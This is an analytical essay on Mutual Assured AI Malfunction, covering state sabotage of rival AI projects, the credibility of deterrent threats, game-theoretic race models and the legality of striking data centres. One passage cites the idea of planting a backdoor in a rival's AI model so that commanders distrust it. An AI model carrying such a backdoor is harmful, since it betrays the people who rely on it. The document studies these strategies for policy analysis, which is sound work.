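No strategy gained more than three years if the attack came in the last year before superintelligence. Even a limited campaign would have to hit dozens of sites. The target could recover much of the loss by giving 90% of its surviving computing power to its leading AI company. A weak strike might leave that company with more computing power than it would otherwise have had. China would find such a campaign almost impossible, because it would have more targets to hit and is less able to send forces overseas.

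The simulation covers only the destruction of chips and chip factories, so it does not show that cyber sabotage would fail. It also assumes that construction continues as planned after the strikes, though private investors and insurers might well withdraw. Delaney suggests that China could plant a backdoor in an American model, or claim to have planted one, and that American commanders might then hesitate to use the model for anything important. Backups would not solve this, because the saved copies might contain the backdoor too.

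The strategic value of a delay depends on the gap between the rivals. If B is six months ahead of A and A delays B by two years, A could overtake B. That would hurt B enough to deter it, but B would then see the sabotage as an attempt to win the race. A would have to slow its own project too to convince B that it was only preserving a balance.

### Whether the threat is believable

A threat to attack another nuclear power's data centres may not be credible, because the attack could lead to nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war, particularly if they were unsure that sabotage would work. Most governments also regard training AI as normal and bombing data centres as outrageous. China has weakened its own threats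 by issuing many "final warnings" over the years without acting on them.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change, as they did towards nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. A state could also escalate gradually, carrying out its early threats to make later ones more believable. MIRI, otherwise critical, agrees that this might help.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works even if nobody can trace the sabotage, because a government that expects its project to fail has less reason to start it. But they also want the first acts of sabotage to warn the target that it has crossed a line. If the target mistakes the sabotage for a software error, it does not learn that another state objects, or what that state wants it to stop doing. The state carrying out the sabotage will therefore find it hard to keep its role secret and still send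 a clear message.

Some American analysts now discuss such threats openly. In September 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, published *Superpowers and AGI* for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reports that Stokes wants the United States to prepare options, including strikes on Chinese data centres, in case China reaches AGI first. Stokes thinks cyber sabotage might not provoke large-scale retaliation, because states already accept some hacking as normal. The French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* quotes him as warning that military strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. The report is not government policy, but such public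 planning could make an American threat more credible to Beijing.

### Whether the target backs down

Even a believable threat of sabotage may not persuade a government to stop its AI project. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a government that stops its project loses much the same thing as one whose project is sabotaged. A government that will lose its project either way might as well try to finish it.

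A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *G* be what B would gain from success, *q* the probability that sabotage stops the project, and *C* everything B would lose by trying and failing, including wasted money and war damage. B gains nothing by stopping, so it stops only if

*qC* > (1 − *q*)*G*

*C* has to exceed only a ninth of *G* if sabotage works nine times in ten, but all of *G* if it works half the time. When *G* is the value of lasting dominance over every rival, A could impose a loss that large only by attacking much more than the project. This is why MIRI expects MAIM to drift from denial towards punishment, which is usually less stable.

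Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM could be useful even against a determined rival. Protecting a project from sabotage takes time and money, and the threat might persuade B to choose safer methods of development. If B carried on and fortified its data centres, other states would know that its intentions were hostile. The first two points are persuasive, though they are about slowing B down rather than deterring it. The third is doubtful, since B might fortify its data centres simply because A had threatened to sabotage them.

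Delaney sees some reasons for the United States to give way. American voters care little about gaining a decisive advantage over China but would care a great deal about avoiding a nuclear war. A China worried enough to attack would probably also accept limits on its own AI, which would make a deal easier to reach. But an American president might not want to look weak.

Wildeford and Delaney describe, without endorsing, the opposite policy, in which the United States would promise massive retaliation for any sabotage, harden its data centres and conceal its progress. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a related 2022 proposal by Baum and colleagues, in which threats to retaliate for attacks on essential AI infrastructure allow rival AI powers to coexist. A government could easily combine this with MAIM by threatening its rival's data centres while promising to retaliate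 for attacks on its own. If both sides did so, peace would depend on which threat each took more seriously.

Delaney's review groups the argument for MAIM into three premises and gives each a rough probability. China has a 70% chance of fearing disempowerment. If it does, it has a 60% chance of carrying out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months. If that happens, the United States has a 60% chance of backing down. Delaney multiplies the three to get about 25% and presents this as the chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months. By these estimates, though, the sabotage alone would cause such a delay in 42% of cases. The 25% is better understood as the chance that China sabotages American AI and the United States then backs down. It leaves out the outcome that supporters of MAIM most want, in which the threat works without any sabotage.

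### A model in which fear of disaster fails to deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses game theory to ask whether the danger of a catastrophe would restrain states that are racing to deploy AGI. Two identical states can each deploy first, at a cost *I*. The AGI is worth *V* if it is safe, which has probability π. If it is unsafe, both states suffer a disaster that costs each of them *D*. The state that deploys first is the leader, and the other, the follower, receives a share *S* of the value. Their expected payoffs are:

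Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

A state races if leading is better than following. The cost of the disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when Tan sets them equal. The value at which racing becomes worthwhile is

*V*\* = *I* / [(1 − 2*S*)π]

Suppose deployment costs 10, the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, and the follower gets nothing. Each state will race once the AGI is worth more than 12.5, whether a disaster would mean a loss of 200 or 2,000. A state with no rival would wait until the expected gain outweighed the risk, at 62.5 for the smaller disaster or 512.5 for the larger. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and this higher threshold the "suicide region", because states deploy there even though they expect to lose by it. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that waits can expect to survive, so the more destructive a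 war would be, the stronger its reason not to start one.

Tan stresses the assumption that the winner takes nearly everything, which keeps the threshold low. If the follower received 40% of the value, the threshold in the example would rise from 12.5 to 62.5, and with an equal split neither state would have a reason to race. But the harm from the disaster cancels out as long as the follower's share is below half. The more important assumption is that if one state holds back, the other will deploy anyway, with the same risk to both. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as a given, not as a choice that anyone could deter.

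A 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for RAND starts earlier, when both states can still choose whether to race. According to Tan's summary, they find that mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm from unsafe AI exceeds the advantage of being first. The two models' results differ mainly because the models describe different stages.

Tan's model contains no sabotage, but it is easy to add. If sabotage imposes an expected cost *K* on whichever state moves first, and on nobody else, *K* does not cancel out and the threshold becomes

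*V*\* = (*I* + *K*) / [(1 − 2*S*)π]

In the example, setting *K* to 30 would raise the threshold from 12.5 to 50. Tan reaches a similar result for a financial penalty on the first state to deploy. The model is therefore good evidence that a shared danger may not restrain a race already under way, but it does not show that threats of sabotage would fail. Their success depends on whether states can make *K* large enough, and the evidence on what sabotage can achieve gives some reason to doubt that they can.

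Tan also finds, more troublingly for MAIM, that reliable monitoring would calm the early stages of a race, but that a state that saw its rival about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system of its own. Tan would therefore combine monitoring with an agreement to share the gains. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr also seeks an alternative to threats of preventive war, in mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Resilience conflicts with MAIM because the spare data centres that would help a country survive an attack also make it harder to deter.

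### Remote data centres and threats against civilians

If A's threat failed and A carried it out with missiles, the attack would start an armed conflict, and the targeting rules would apply from the first strike. The attack would separately need a justification under the UN Charter, which it would probably lack.

Building data centres far from cities would make the proportionality rule easier to satisfy. Delaney recommends remote sites, separate from critical military and civilian infrastructure, to supporters of MAIM because sabotage there would kill fewer people and be less likely to escalate. If B moved its training run from the shared data centre to a desert site with a small staff, A could expect bombing to kill far fewer people. The move would also help B meet its duty under Article 58 of Additional Protocol I to avoid, as far as feasible, placing military objectives in or near densely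 populated areas.

Putting a data centre in a remote place protects civilians from explosions, but they can still be harmed by losing a service that runs on it. If a desert data centre holds a hospital's records, malware that shuts it down can harm patients hundreds of kilometres away. For cyber operations, keeping civilian customers off B's servers matters more than distance. A remote site used only for training would reduce both risks, but B might be reluctant to build one because doing so would make its project easier to attack lawfully.

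A remote location does not make a data centre a military objective. Supporters of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) would sabotage a project because of what it might do to the balance of power, which is not the legal test. A government project to design weapons could qualify, but a private company's training run with no military customer probably would not, even if it alarmed the attacking state. If the target state responded to a first round of strikes by taking over the surviving data centres for a military project, the attacking state would have a better legal case for striking them again.

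The legal difficulties change as A climbs the ladder:

| Step | Example | Main issue in an armed conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | A copies B's weights | Copying is not an attack |
| Covert sabotage | A secretly spoils a training run | States disagree about whether this is an attack |
| Open cyberattack | A shuts down the data centre | The centre must be a military objective if this is an attack, and civilian users may suffer |
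| Physical attack | A bombs the data centre | The same target test applies, and A must also count expected deaths and damage |
| Wider hostilities | A blacks out B's cities until B ends the project | A may be attacking civilian objects to put pressure on B |

The last step is the hardest to reconcile with the principle of distinction. A power station can be a military objective if it supplies B's army, but not merely because a blackout would make B's government reconsider its AI policy, since that would be only a political advantage. Once a war has begun, the threat alone may also be unlawful. Article 51(2) of Additional Protocol I prohibits threats of violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians. A would probably reply that it meant to influence B's leaders, not to terrify the public, but that would be harder to argue if A had broadcast the threat to B's cities in midwinter.

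Delaney's list of what China might do includes two even more extreme measures. One is repeatedly assassinating leading AI researchers, who are normally civilians. The other is detonating a nuclear weapon high above the United States so that its electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics over a wide area. China could not direct the pulse at AI chips and spare hospital equipment, so the attack would almost certainly be indiscriminate. It might set American AI back by years, which more precise sabotage probably could not do.
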